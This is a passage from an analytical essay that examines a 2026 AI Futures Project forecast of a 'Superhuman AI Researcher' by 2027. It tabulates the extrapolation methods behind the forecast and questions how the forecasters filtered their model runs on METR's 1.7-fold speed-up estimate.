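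Eleven days before Naam's essay, the AI Futures Project had moved its forecasts the other way, toward earlier dates. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Three months earlier, even Daniel Kokotajlo, the group's most aggressive forecaster, had given a 50% chance of reaching that point by the start of 2029.

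The main cause was METR's assessment that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. From this, Lifland and colleagues estimated a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI alone, which they calculate is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. The scenario therefore predicted progress that was too fast on the two 2025 benchmarks but, by this estimate, too slow in AI's contribution to research, which mattered most to its writers.

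They extended several trends to see when they would reach the superhuman researcher.

| What they extrapolated | Predicted arrival |
|---|---|
| AI's "research taste", or judgement about which experiments to run, at its recent linear rate | July or September 2027 |
| How much employees say AI speeds up their work, as an exponential | Mid-2028 |
| Shares of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
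| Growth in the speed-up gained per point on the Epoch index | July or December 2027 |
| Their full model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The five methods give dates within about a year and a half of one another, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Several of them use data from the same company over the same recent months, so an error in measuring that period would shift their dates in the same direction. Lifland and colleagues also acknowledge that the employees' reports may be too optimistic. When they required the full model to match a 1.2-fold speed-up in May as well as a 1.7-fold speed-up in November, its date moved later, because the runs that matched both had been growing more slowly than the others.

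Even with Kokotajlo's settings, the full model had assigned less than a 4% chance to a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November. A forecaster who trusted the model would have doubted METR's estimate, but Lifland and colleagues trusted the estimate and kept only the few simulated histories that agreed with it. That is a legitimate way to update if the observation is solid. But METR would not have been surprised by a total speed-up of 1.3 or 3, and if AI accounts for 80% of it on a logarithmic scale, AI's own contribution could be anywhere from 1.3^0.8 ≈ 1.2 to 3^0.8 ≈ 2.4. Filtering on exactly 1.7 ignores this uncertainty. It also relies on the extreme runs of a model that had just failed a test, and the forecasters reached no firm conclusion about what had gone wrong.

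The real-world data Naam cites don't quite contradict this revision, although he lists it among the forecasts they contradict. The data come from other companies and mostly concern how long a task AI can finish reliably, while the revision depends on how fast Anthropic's models are improving. The data and the revision could both be right if AI speeds up research through many short tasks that people assign and check. The forecast of a superhuman researcher requires more, because such a system would have to do long, badly specified work, where the companies' own figures are weakest.
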